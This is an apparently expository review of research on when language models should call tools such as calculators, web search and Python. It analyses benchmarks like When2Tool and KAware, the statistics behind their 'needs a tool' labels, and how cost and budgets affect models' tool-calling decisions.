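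Every model made the wrong decision on at least a quarter of the queries, but their mistakes differed. Qwen3-8B used the calculator far too often and the search tool too little. Qwen3-4B did the reverse, though less strongly. The Llama models mostly did not use the calculator, and Llama-3.2-3B used it slightly more often on problems it could solve alone (31%) than on those it couldn't (25%). A general instruction to call tools less would therefore help Qwen3-8B with arithmetic but make the Llama models worse.

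### How strict is ten out of ten?

If a model has probability p of answering a query correctly on each run, it gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰. For a model that is right 95% of the time, this is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

About 40% of the queries that the model answers correctly 19 times out of 20 still get the label "needs a tool". The label also depends heavily on chance. If the researchers repeated the ten runs, it would change for about 48% of queries like these. A model has an even chance of avoiding the label when its accuracy on the query is about 93%. That accuracy would be 87% with five runs and 95% with fifteen.

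Cheng and colleagues tested how much these settings matter. Averaged over the four models, the share of arithmetic problems needing a tool rose from 26.2% with five runs to 32.0% with ten and 34.7% with fifteen. On TruthfulQA, it rose from 22.5% to 28.2% and 31.4%. Changing the temperature had a smaller effect. They regard the increase as intended, since a stricter test should find more problems that need a tool, and they conclude that their findings don't depend on a particular setting. But the exact percentages do, because with enough runs, any query on which the model has some chance of error will be labelled as needing a tool.

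This strictness probably inflates the underuse figures and lowers the overuse figures. The researchers recorded tool use with the model always picking its most probable next token, which removes the randomness behind some of the errors in the ten runs. A model that skipped the calculator in this setting may often have been about to answer correctly, but the label still counted the skip as underuse.

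Repeated runs can also overstate what a model knows, because they measure only whether its answers are consistently right. For example, a model with no information about a yes/no question may still lean towards "yes" and give that answer in all ten runs. If "yes" happens to be right, the query gets the label "no tool needed".

### Three questions in When2Tool

When2Tool, the benchmark introduced in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, approaches the problem by controlling difficulty. It has 18 "environments", each a type of task with its own tools. In 15 of them, most tasks take a single call. The other three chain three steps, with each result feeding into the next. The tools run offline, and a program checks the 2,700 final answers in the test set. The environments fall into three groups, based on the question that should decide whether a model makes a call.

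| Question | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I compute this?" | 20 + 20 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | A product of two numbers in the billions |
| "Do I know this?" | The year of the first Moon landing | The year of the Treaty of Tordesillas | The year of the "Accord of Velmorath" |
| "Can I execute this reliably?" | The output of a one-line program | The output of a short loop | The output of a program with dozens of steps |

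One benchmark uses invented entities, games and ciphers, such as the fictional Accord of Velmorath, and puts the answers only where the tools can find them. Every model therefore needs the tools, so the same label can apply to all of them as long as the answers stay out of training data. The task generator uses fixed random seeds and produces identical tasks each time, so a model trained on the published benchmark could learn them. A new seed would solve this.

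For the other tasks, the researchers checked the difficulty levels by running six models without tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 25.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 | 61.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 | 48.9 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.9 | 58.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 69.1 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.7 | 63.7 | 20.6 |
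| Average | 69.4 | 54.4 | 15.5 |

The difficulty levels work as intended on average, but a task labeled "easy" has that label for every model. Qwen3-1.7B failed nearly two thirds of the easy tasks, and Qwen3-32B did better on the medium tasks than Qwen3-1.7B did on the easy ones. One easy task asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", a 32-character string that a small model may never have memorized. Some hard tasks may be easier than their label suggests. One asks how many steps the Collatz procedure takes to get from 27 to 1, and the answer, 111, is famous enough for a model to remember.

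The checks also rely on a correct answer key. One printed example decodes "NWTPYE" with a shift of 11 and gives "CIPHER", but the correct answer is "CLIENT". The error may be only in the write-up, since a program generates the actual tasks. If such errors reached the test, a model that decoded the word correctly would appear to need a tool.

Other benchmarks studied tool-call decisions before When2Tool, although its paper describes it as the first. In 2023, MetaTool asked models whether they needed a tool. In 2024, WTU-Eval ran models with and without tools, and in 2025, When2Call scored four kinds of response. When2Tool's comparison with other benchmarks omits all three. It lists BFCL as a test in which every task needs a tool, although more than a fifth of BFCL's items offer only irrelevant tools. When2Tool adds a range of difficulty within one type of task. A model can't tell easy queries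 from hard ones by subject alone, because "20 + 20" and a product of two huge numbers are both arithmetic. But the length of the numbers is still a cue to difficulty, as are strange names like Velmorath.

### Telling a model to call less

With no instruction about when to use tools, the six models each made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls on the 2,250 tasks outside the three-step environments. On the 750 easy ones, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. The researchers treat both figures as overuse. The Llama figure is good evidence of overuse, because that model could do about three quarters of the easy tasks without tools. Many of Qwen3-1.7B's calls were probably justified, because it failed many of the easy tasks without tools.

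Llama-3.1-8B made 3,708 calls on these tasks, although it had used Cheng's calculator on only 19% of the arithmetic problems. Whether a model overuses tools evidently depends on the tools, the prompt and the task as well as the model.

The study compared five prompt settings. One required tool use, one gave no instruction, and the other three discouraged calls with increasing force. Qwen3-32B made almost as many calls with no instruction (2,404) as when tool use was required (2,559). It still made 451 when the prompt forbade tools.

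The table below shows what the three discouraging prompts did on average across the six models, compared with no instruction. The last two columns show the accuracy lost divided by the number of calls saved per task, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Instruction | Calls saved per easy task | Points of accuracy lost, easy | Calls saved per hard task | Points of accuracy lost, hard | Points lost per call saved, easy | Points lost per call saved, hard |
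|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use tools only if necessary | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44.4 |
| Tools are expensive, use them sparingly | 0.55 | 6.3 | 0.35 | 11.1 | 11.3 | 31.5 |
| Do not use any tools | 0.72 | 18.1 | 0.69 | 41.4 | 25.2 | 60.4 |

Asking models to call tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect, and the 44.4 in that row comes from dividing by a very small number. The "sparingly" prompt cut many more calls, but accuracy fell nearly three times as much per call removed on hard tasks as on easy ones.

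Part of that difference follows from how the tasks were built. When a model drops a call on an easy task, it can usually still work out the answer, but on a hard task it succeeds without a call only 15.5% of the time. Even a prompt that removed calls at random would therefore lower accuracy more on hard tasks. The number of calls saved is better evidence of how well models choose which calls to drop. The researchers conclude that discouraging prompts cut calls indiscriminately. The models weren't selective enough, but they were somewhat selective, since the "sparingly" prompt saved more than 1.5 times as many calls on easy tasks as on hard ones.

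*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* also breaks down its results for three models, which differ widely in ways the averages don't show. For Qwen3-14B, the "sparingly" prompt lowered accuracy by 15 points per saved call on easy tasks and 58 on hard ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, it reduced calls at all three difficulty levels, yet accuracy rose slightly on easy and medium tasks and hardly changed on hard ones, so many of that model's calls had evidently not been useful.

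Results like these support the advice in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) to compare models under several prompt wordings and to report both their accuracy and how often they call tools. According to the same paper, a steady call rate doesn't prove consistency, because a model may make the same number of calls on different queries each time.

When2Tool also tests directly whether model-specific labels are worth the effort. It trains one probe on difficulty levels and another on a model's own results without tools, then uses each to steer Qwen3-4B's calls. At one setting where the call rates were close, the model-specific probe gave 84.8% accuracy with 0.46 calls per task, compared with 82.2% and 0.47 for the difficulty-based probe. The advantage is small, and the model-specific probe also had 1.5 times as much training data.

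### Need as a matter of degree

A yes/no label doesn't distinguish a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is never right. In March 2025, Xu and colleagues proposed a graded measure, the share of correct answers a model gives when it answers the same question several times without tools. They describe a large "uncertain region" between the questions a model clearly can answer and those it clearly can't, where the best decision depends on the cost of the tool. Their work preceded the study by Cheng and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first procedure to base tool need on a model's measured ability.

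Xu and colleagues found that models free to decide when to use tools used them at nearly the same rate on questions they usually got right as on questions they usually got wrong. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples that called the tool for questions it often got wrong and answered directly for questions it often got right. On arithmetic, its calculator use fell from 75% of problems to 45%, and its accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Choosing the examples by how often the model's answers agreed with each other, instead of how often they were correct, gave only 80% accuracy, presumably because a model can repeat the same mistake.

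*The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, from April 2026, takes the graded approach much further by having each model answer each of 1,379 mathematics questions 1,024 times without tools. Most of the questions were from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 60 were from a competition for strong high-school students. With this many runs, a model whose true accuracy on a question is 95% will usually score within about 1.4 percentage points of that. This requires about 1.4 million answers per model, compared with about 48,000 for ten runs on each of Cheng's queries.

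The researchers then gave the models a Python interpreter and compared the number of calls with the score. If a model called Python only when it needed to, it should make fewer calls as its score rises, but they found no consistent relationship. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it could almost always answer alone, and both it and Gemini 3 often made no calls on questions they almost never got right. Python helped Qwen3-8B most where its unaided accuracy was between 20% and 40%, and began to do harm at around 80%.

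A simpler test in the same study ran each model eight times on each question. A question counted as "simple" for a model if it answered correctly in at least half of the runs, and as "complex" otherwise. The table gives GSM8K results for some of the 16 models. ReTool-32B had special training in using Python.

| Model | Simple: alone | Simple: with Python | Calls per simple question | Complex: alone | Complex: with Python | Calls per complex question |
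|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 | 62.9 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 97.6 | 0.56 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 0.92 |
| ReTool-32B | 98.1 | 91.8 | 3.09 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 2.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | 39.4 | 0.70 | 23.2 | 8.9 | 0.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro called Python about equally often on both kinds of question, although it gained 51 points on the complex ones and lost 11 on the simple ones. Across all the models, the average was 0.93 calls per simple question. The researchers suggest that needless calls lower accuracy by cluttering the text the model is working with.

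Tool calls can't explain the whole drop. GPT-5.2 made at most one call per ten simple questions, so calls alone could lower its score by 4.3 points only if they spoiled over 40% of the answers where it made one. The instructions that come with a tool may also lower the score, even when the model doesn't use the tool. A small part of the drop may be an artefact, because the same eight runs determine which questions count as simple and provide the "alone" scores. Questions that a model got right by luck count as simple, and its accuracy on them would fall in any new set of runs.

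Model-specific labels also reflect any fault in the runs used to produce them. By this test, 959 of the 1,319 grade-school problems were "complex" for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 227 were for the far smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Claude is very unlikely to be worse than Llama at grade-school mathematics, so something else, such as the format of its answers, probably caused many of its failures.

The rules in these studies set very different standards for doing without a tool. The next table shows how likely each rule is to label a query "needs a tool", given the model's chance of answering it correctly. The middle column shows the result of relying on one run.

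| Chance of a correct answer | All ten runs must be right | One run must be right | Four of eight runs must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 95% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 70% | 97% | 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 36% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 94% |

If a model that is right 70% of the time answers directly, the ten-run rule will almost always count this as underuse, while the four-of-eight rule will almost always count it as correct restraint. Wang and colleagues treat the threshold as a choice that can depend on how much risk is acceptable and how much efficiency matters. A question about a medicine dose calls for a stricter threshold than a quiz question, so the correct decision depends on the situation as well as on the model.

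### Why models prefer tools

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* offers two explanations for overuse. One is that models underestimate what they know. To test this, the researchers collected pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, one with few tool calls and one with many, and trained models to prefer the one with few. ReTool-32B then made 83% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by 3 points, while Qwen3-8B made 23% fewer and gained 1 point.

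This shows that many of the calls were unnecessary but is weak evidence about their cause, because training a model to prefer solutions with fewer calls should reduce its calls whether or not it had misjudged its knowledge. The training also reduced calls on difficult problems. On the 2024 competition questions, Qwen3-8B made fewer calls and its accuracy dropped from 43% to 33%, though there were only 30 questions.

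The other explanation is that training rewards only correct final answers. The researchers express the condition for a worthwhile call as

ΔP > (λ/R) · ΔC,

where ΔP is the increase in the chance of a correct answer, ΔC is the extra cost of the call, R is the reward for a correct answer, and λ is the weight given to cost. If training ignores cost, λ is zero, and even a tiny improvement justifies a call. During reinforcement learning of this kind, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from 2.2 calls per competition problem to 6.8.

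To test this explanation, the researchers continued the training but subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct solution. Across three sets of problems, calls per question fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by about a point for the smaller model and rose by about a point for the larger. This is better evidence than the preference training provides, because the researchers changed the suspected cause itself.

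Training that rewards only correct answers explains useless tool calls more easily than harmful ones, because a model trained this way should learn to avoid calls that make its answers worse. It may not learn this if most of its training problems are hard enough for Python to help, since it can then develop a general habit of calling Python and apply it to easy questions too. The experiments covered only mathematics with a Python interpreter, so they don't show whether the same habit explains needless web searches.

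## Is a tool call worth making whenever the model needs help?

Running a model without tools shows whether it can answer a query alone, but not whether a tool would improve the answer. Wu and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B to square numbers of up to 40 digits. It scored zero alone, so it needed help with every problem, but it also scored zero when it had to use a calculator. A benchmark that judges calls only by whether the model needed help would mark all of those calls as correct, even though none led to a right answer.

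### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues separate three properties of a tool call. Need is whether the model falls short of an acceptable score without the tool. Utility is how much the call changes the score. Affordability is whether that change justifies the price. The researchers measure these properties by running each model on every query with no tool, with a required tool call, and with the model free to decide whether to call.

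Let s_NT(x) be the model's score on query x with no tool and s_AT(x) its score when it always calls the tool, both between 0 and 1. The utility of the call is

Δ(x) = s_AT(x) − s_NT(x).

Since no score can exceed 1, Δ(x) is at most 1 − s_NT(x). An answer that scores 0.9 without a tool can gain at most 0.1 from a call, but it can lose up to 0.9. Need limits how much a call can help, but a call may not help even when need is high.

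If calls are free, the best policy is to call the tool wherever Δ(x) is positive. If the budget allows only K calls, the best policy takes the K largest positive gains. Writing S_K for that set of queries, the total gain is

Gain_K = Σ Δ(x), summed over the queries x in S_K.

Suppose four queries arrive in order, the utilities of calling a tool on them are 0.1, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the budget allows two calls. The best policy calls the tool on the last two queries and gains 0.8. A model that calls it on the first two loses 0.1.

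Wu and colleagues call the best policy's score "optimal". It is a hindsight bound, calculated by keeping the better of the two results for each query. A real model has to decide before it knows what the tool will return or how well it will use the result. *ToolGate* (2026) points out that the exact value of a call can't be measured from a single run.

Chance also raises the bound. Suppose a tool has no effect, and a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly. It scores about 50% with or without the tool, but keeping the better of the two results for each question gives about 75%. Part of the gap between a model's score and the "optimal" one may therefore come from chance rather than bad decisions.

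### What a search does to good and bad answers

The experiment tested six open models and GPT-5.5 with a web search tool and a calculator. The search tasks were to describe 500 entities mentioned in real chats, answer 500 real user queries, and answer 314 short factual questions from BFCL. The calculator tasks were word problems with large numbers, products of several numbers, and squares of very long numbers. For the first two search tasks, GPT-4o split each response into claims and checked them online, and the score was the share of correct claims.

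The results for GPT-OSS-120B on the entity questions show how utility depends on need. The researchers sorted its scores into low (up to 0.1), middle and high (0.9 and above) bands, and counted the model as needing the tool when its score without it was low or middle. The table shows the results when the model was forced to search.

| Score without search | Questions | Moved up a band | Same band | Moved down a band |
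|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or middle (tool need) | 350 | 154 (44%) | 188 | 8 |
| High (no tool need) | 150 | Not possible | 102 | 48 (32%) |

Search improved 44% of the answers that needed help and worsened 32% of those that were already good. Wu and colleagues conclude that many calls are redundant, since 290 answers (58%) stayed in the same band. That conclusion goes too far, because an answer's score could rise from 0.2 to 0.8 without leaving the middle band. The hindsight policy would search on 61% of the questions, or about 305, which is roughly twice the number that moved up a band, so about half of the improvements happened within a band.

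The 32% figure may also overstate the harm. An answer in the top band can only stay there or fall, so some of those 48 drops might have occurred even if the model had written its second answer without a search.

In one case where search hurt, GPT-OSS-120B was asked what it knew about "Sky Blue". Without search, it described the colour and scored 1. With search, it found results about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and a women's team in New Jersey, so it wrote about the clubs and scored 0.58. Some of its claims were wrong, but the topic had also changed, and general remarks about a colour are easier to get right than the history of a football club.

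Strong models can gain far more from tools than they lose. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding details in crowded images, tools turned 129 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers into right ones and 15 right answers into wrong ones. *ReVision* (2026) describes a similar pattern for Qwen3.5-397B on 11,572 questions about images. Tools raised the model's accuracy on all six benchmarks, although it got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them.

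### Letting the model decide

The next table gives each policy's score on the entity questions for five of the seven models. For the last two policies, it also gives the percentage of questions that led to a search.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Searched when the model decides (%) | Best in hindsight | Searched in hindsight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32 | 0.94 | 39 |
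| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30 | 0.81 | 61 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92 | 0.85 | 59 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56 | 0.88 | 51 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.88 | 51 |

Search barely changed GPT-5.5's average score because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The hindsight score implies that searches added 0.09 to the average where they helped, so they must have subtracted about 0.08 where they did harm. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to search, it did so on about a third of the questions and gained nothing overall. Some of these gains and losses are probably noise, because GPT-5.5 ran at a temperature of 1, which makes its answers vary from run to run. A second set of no-tool runs would show how much is noise.

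GPT-OSS-120B was better at choosing which questions to search on, but it searched too seldom. Searching on a random 30% of the questions would have raised its score from 0.61 to about 0.66. Its own choices raised it to 0.72, nearly three quarters of the gain from always searching. On the real user queries, it scored 0.57 when it decided for itself, 0.53 when it never searched, and 0.45 when it always searched. Mistral never searched on the entity questions, although always searching would have raised its score by 0.13.

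Forcing GPT-5.5 to search on the BFCL questions lowered its score from 0.65 to 0.57. Searching corrected 11% of its answers but turned about 19% from right to wrong. An outdated answer key may account for some of the latter. For example, the key lists Warren Buffett as chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, but he left that post at the end of 2025, so a model that looked this up in 2026 could be marked wrong for a correct answer. The weaker models knew far less about these subjects and gained a lot from searching, with GPT-OSS-120B's score doubling from 0.38 to 0.76.

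A calculator doesn't return irrelevant or outdated results, but using one can still have negative utility. On plain multiplication, it raised Gemma3-27B's score from 0.42 to 1.00. On the word problems, being forced to use it lowered the scores of six of the seven models, including Mistral's, which fell from 0.52 to 0.28. The model has to work out what to calculate, which the calculator can't do for it. In Wu's experiment, a limit of 512 tokens per response may also have left too little room to reason about a tool's result. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found a related trade-off, in which models that could run code made fewer arithmetic errors but more errors of logic and more unjustified assumptions.

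### Spending a limited number of calls

To test affordability, Wu and colleagues gave the models a budget of $10,000 for the 500 entity questions and varied the price of a search. At $25 per search, for example, a model could afford 400. The prompt included the price, the budget, and the number of questions answered and searches made so far. One version also included the number of searches remaining. If a model overspent, only the searches within its budget counted towards its gain.

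Most models searched less as the price of a search rose, but they still overspent. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to its budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma3-27B and another Qwen3 model often exceeded their budgets even when a search cost more than $50. When the prompt left out the number of remaining searches, no model controlled its spending, although calculating that number takes only a multiplication, a subtraction and a division.

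The models were also poor at choosing which questions to search on. With the smallest budgets, some of them occasionally found the most valuable search, but their choices matched the best ones less closely as the budget grew. Telling the models the price of a search slightly reduced most models' gains and greatly reduced those of Mistral and Llama.

Some of this shortfall was unavoidable. The model saw one question at a time, while the hindsight policy could pick from all 500 after seeing the results. Even a very good decision-maker would sometimes use a search on question 20 that would have helped more on question 400. But this doesn't justify using too many searches when the prompt states how many are left. Ranking the questions by need, as estimated from the models' activations, made better use of limited budgets on average, but it also required access to all the questions in advance.

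### A tax on using tools

A tool can lower accuracy even when it works properly, because the model has to follow a procedure to use it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this loss the "tool-use tax". They gave three models 500 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, each in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences, such as remarks about other people doing similar things. The main comparison has four steps, each adding one part of tool use. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

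| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons step by step, no tools | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Prompt in the style of tool use, no tools | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Calls a calculator that returns nothing useful | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Calls a working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The changes from row to row add up to the total effect. For Qwen3-4B, the prompt style lowered the score by 0.6 points, making calls lowered it by another 54.2, and getting real results raised it by 21.4, for a net loss of 33.4 points. The other two models lost 14 to 16 points overall.

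In Zhang and colleagues' results for the original problems, which have no distracting sentences, the working calculator lowered accuracy by 40 points for Qwen3-4B, 16 for Qwen3-32B and 18 for GPT-4.1-mini. All three losses are larger than the averages that include the distractions, so the results don't support the paper's account of this as a weakness that appears when the text contains distractions.

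The split between the loss from calling the tool and the gain from real results is also doubtful. The prompt for the working calculator required the model to use it for all arithmetic. If the same rule applied when the calculator returned nothing useful, a model that obeyed it had no permitted way to solve the problem. The fall from 84.8% to 30.6% would then partly measure the effect of a broken calculator, which would exaggerate both the loss from calling and the later gain. The net loss doesn't depend on this split, but it may also come partly from the prompts, since one asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer and the other asked for a brief explanation after it.

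When the researchers made the calculator return the correct final answer whatever the model entered, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 52% to 89%, so the model's main problem was deciding what to calculate or completing all the steps. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 82%, which means it still got nearly one problem in five wrong after the calculator had returned the correct answer.

On the multi-hop questions of HotpotQA, the tax was much smaller, with tools lowering accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 points. The tools mainly searched text that was already in the prompt, so they had little to add. Both tests therefore measure tool use where the models had little need for it, so they don't show that the tax would outweigh the benefit of fetching information the model lacks.

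### When an unneeded call is prudent

Someone who is fairly sure of a train time may still check it before an important journey. Models make similar checks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B-Thinking running Python to verify its own reasoning, and *RideWay* (2026) notes that an extra call may confirm that something is available. If the model was already right, such a check counts as overuse under a label based on runs without tools, as do the searches that Xie and colleagues counted as waste.

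To weigh the cost of a call against the cost of a mistake, let p be the chance that the model is right alone, q the chance that it is right after a call, c the cost of the call, and L the cost of a wrong answer. Answering directly has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and calling first costs c + (1 − q)L. The call is worth making if

(q − p)L > c.

Suppose a user asks what the mains voltage is in another country. The model has a 95% chance of answering correctly, a search would raise that to 99%, and each search costs 1 cent. A wrong answer might cost 10 cents in a quiz but $200 if the user is about to plug in equipment. The last row shows an obscure quiz question that the model probably can't answer and for which search hardly helps.

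| Situation | Chance of being right: alone, after search | Expected cost of answering now | Expected cost of searching first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage, in a quiz | 95%, 99% | 0.5 cents | 1.1 cents | Answer |
| Voltage, before plugging in equipment | 95%, 99% | $10.00 | $2.01 | Search |
| Obscure quiz question | 40%, 42% | 6.0 cents | 6.8 cents | Answer |

Searching becomes worthwhile for the voltage question once a mistake costs more than 25 cents. The model's knowledge is the same in the first two rows, so no label based on that knowledge alone can be right for both. In the last row, the model needs a tool, but the search isn't worth its price.

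The case for prudence also depends on checking not making the answer worse. For most of Wu's models, q was lower than p on average when they had to use a calculator for word problems. When q is lower than p, the case against the call gets stronger the more serious a mistake would be.

A test can deal with the objection by telling the model the penalty for a tool call. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 questions from PopQA. A correct answer earned 1 point without retrieval and γ points with it, where γ varied from 0.1 to 0.65 and the prompt included its value. The model should retrieve when γ times its chance of being right after retrieval is at least its chance of being right without it.

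| Policy | Retrieved (%) | Correct (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0 | 22.6 | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100 | 57.8 | 0.213 |
| Model decides, without reasoning first | 97.7 | 61.9 | 0.244 |
| Model decides, after reasoning | 61.4 | 50.1 | 0.283 |
| As above, with an estimate of its chance of being right | 65.3 | 51.2 | 0.293 |

The most accurate policy did not earn the highest reward. That result depends on how heavily the researchers penalized retrieval, because even the smallest penalty cut the reward for a correct answer by 35%. If γ had been 0.9 throughout, always retrieving would have earned 0.52, while never retrieving would still have earned only 0.226. The test also gives every mistake a reward of zero, so it doesn't cover cases where a wrong answer does damage.

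Qwen3-8B could weigh cost against uncertainty when it was given the odds. In a simple game, it had to find a prize in one of three boxes, and each box it checked before guessing reduced the prize's value. It followed the best strategy in 94% of games when the prompt gave the probability for each box, and in 23% when it didn't. On real questions, a model has to estimate its own chance of being right, and Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was very inaccurate until Ding and colleagues corrected it using the model's past results.

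Telling a model the penalty for each tool call doesn't guarantee that it will respond sensibly. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested models with a search tool that sometimes stopped returning anything useful. They told the models that each call carried a penalty of 0.05 and a correct answer a reward of 1. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters still tended to search until their last permitted action, and did no better than when they were told only the limit on actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 became much more willing to answer and got more questions right, but it stopped searching whether or not the results had been useful.

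Someone also has to decide how much a tool call should count against the model, and the call's fee is only one factor. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that tools with no fee still accounted for 4% to 12% of the cost of a run, because their results add text for the model to read and lead to further steps. To account for burdens on the user, such as waiting or repeating a request, *RideWay* derives penalties from people's choices between pairs of conversations. It sets separate penalties for an extra tool call and an extra turn, since a call may get the user something they want, while another turn often just makes them wait.

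## Do models act on what they say they need?

MetaTool and MeCa prompt a model to state whether it needs a tool, while WTU-Eval and When2Tool record whether it calls one. KAware does both on the same tasks, so researchers can compare a model's answers with its actions. Li and colleagues (not the Li who led the work on MeCa) introduced the benchmark in June 2026 in *From Knowing to Acting*. They call the testing procedure KAPRO, for "Knowing-Acting Quadrant Probe".

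### From tool descriptions to tasks

The researchers collected 65,770 descriptions of tools from existing benchmarks and had language models check each one against six criteria.

| Criterion | Example of a tool that meets it |
|---|---|
| Changes something in the world | Sends an email |
| Needs private data | Reads a customer's record |
| Needs real-time data | Gives the current share price |
| Handles formats that language models don't | Generates video |
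| Does complex or exact computation | Runs code |
| Handles more data than a model can take in | Searches terabytes of logs |

A tool that meets any of the six criteria is "external", and one that clearly meets none, such as a translator or a summariser, is "internal". A small Qwen model labelled the tools and GPT-4.1 checked the labels. The researchers dropped any tool that had a vague description or that the two models disagreed on, which left 26,616 external tools and 1,286 internal ones.

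To build the tasks, a language model wrote a short usage scenario for each tool, and software grouped tools with similar scenarios, so flight booking might be grouped with hotel reservation. Another model then wrote a user's request around one, two or three tools from a group. The 310 external tasks need every tool they were built from, the 398 internal tasks need none, and the 368 hybrid tasks need only some. In one hybrid task, the user asks for the capital of France and today's weather there. The model being tested should know the capital but has to look up the weather. A task can have a single step, parallel steps that don't depend on each other, or a chain in which each step uses the result of the one before.

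GPT-5 was then given the intended plan for each task and attempted the task. Li and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5 got it right and its tool use matched the plan, which for an internal task presumably meant making no call. This filter may favour GPT-5 in the results, and they acknowledge that some such bias could remain. It is also unclear how the internal tasks were created, because the published prompt for writing tasks calls for requests that a model can't answer from its training data, while internal tasks should be answerable from that data.

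### Two trials and one score

In the first trial, the model sees the task and the list of tools but doesn't do the task. It marks each tool "true" if the task can't be completed without it and "false" if its own abilities are enough. In a separate second trial, the model receives the task and the tools, with no advice about when to use them. GPT-4.1 judges whether the model completed the task.

Both trials use the same measure of overlap. If T is the set of tools the task requires and X is the set the model chose, the score for the task is

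J(X, T) = |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|,

the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. If both sets are empty, the score is 1. In the French example, a model that chooses the weather tool and also a tool for looking up capitals scores ½. An internal task requires no tools, so one call to a translator makes the score 0/1, or zero. Ten calls would also score zero. Accuracy on internal tasks is therefore just the share of tasks for which the model chose no tool at all.

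Averaging over tasks gives a knowing accuracy K from the first trial and an acting accuracy A from the second. The joint score is their harmonic mean,

2KA / (K + A).

On internal tasks, GPT-5 had a knowing accuracy of 94.22% and an acting accuracy of 58.54%, so its joint score was

(2 × 94.22 × 58.54) / (94.22 + 58.54) = 11,031.3 / 152.76 ≈ 72.2.

An ordinary average would be 76.4. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two scores, and a model can't reach 72.2 without scoring at least 56% on both. If Li and colleagues had measured only whether the two trials agree, a model that named the wrong tool and then called it would get full marks.

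### What the models said and did

The researchers tested 18 models, counting versions with and without a reasoning stage separately. The table shows some of these models. All values are percentages except the joint score.

| Model | External: knowing | External: acting | Internal: knowing | Internal: acting | Internal: joint score | Internal: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97 | 81 | 94 | 59 | 72.2 | 61 |
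| o4-mini | 97 | 83 | 60 | 55 | 57.4 | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 94 | 68 | 33 | 44.2 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 | 86 | 37 | 41 | 38.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 85 | 27 | 52 | 36.0 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99 | 97 | 33 | 17 | 22.7 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 98 | 96 | 45 | 14 | 21.8 | 96 |
| Qwen3-max | 99 | 96 | 13 | 19 | 15.5 | 96 |

Every model had a knowing accuracy of at least 96% on external tasks, but a model could probably score that high without judging which tools it needs. Outside a separate test with distractors, the list seems to contain only the tools the task was built from. If so, a program that marked every tool "true" would get 100% on external tasks, roughly half on hybrid tasks and zero on internal ones. Qwen3-max came close to that pattern with 99%, 51% and 13%, and eleven of the 18 models scored between 51% and 58% on hybrid tasks. GPT-5 scored 97%, 86% and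 94%, so it was clearly distinguishing between tools.

All 18 models had a lower joint score on internal tasks than on external ones. Qwen3-max completed 96% of the internal tasks but called a tool on about 81% of them, so its joint score was 15.5.

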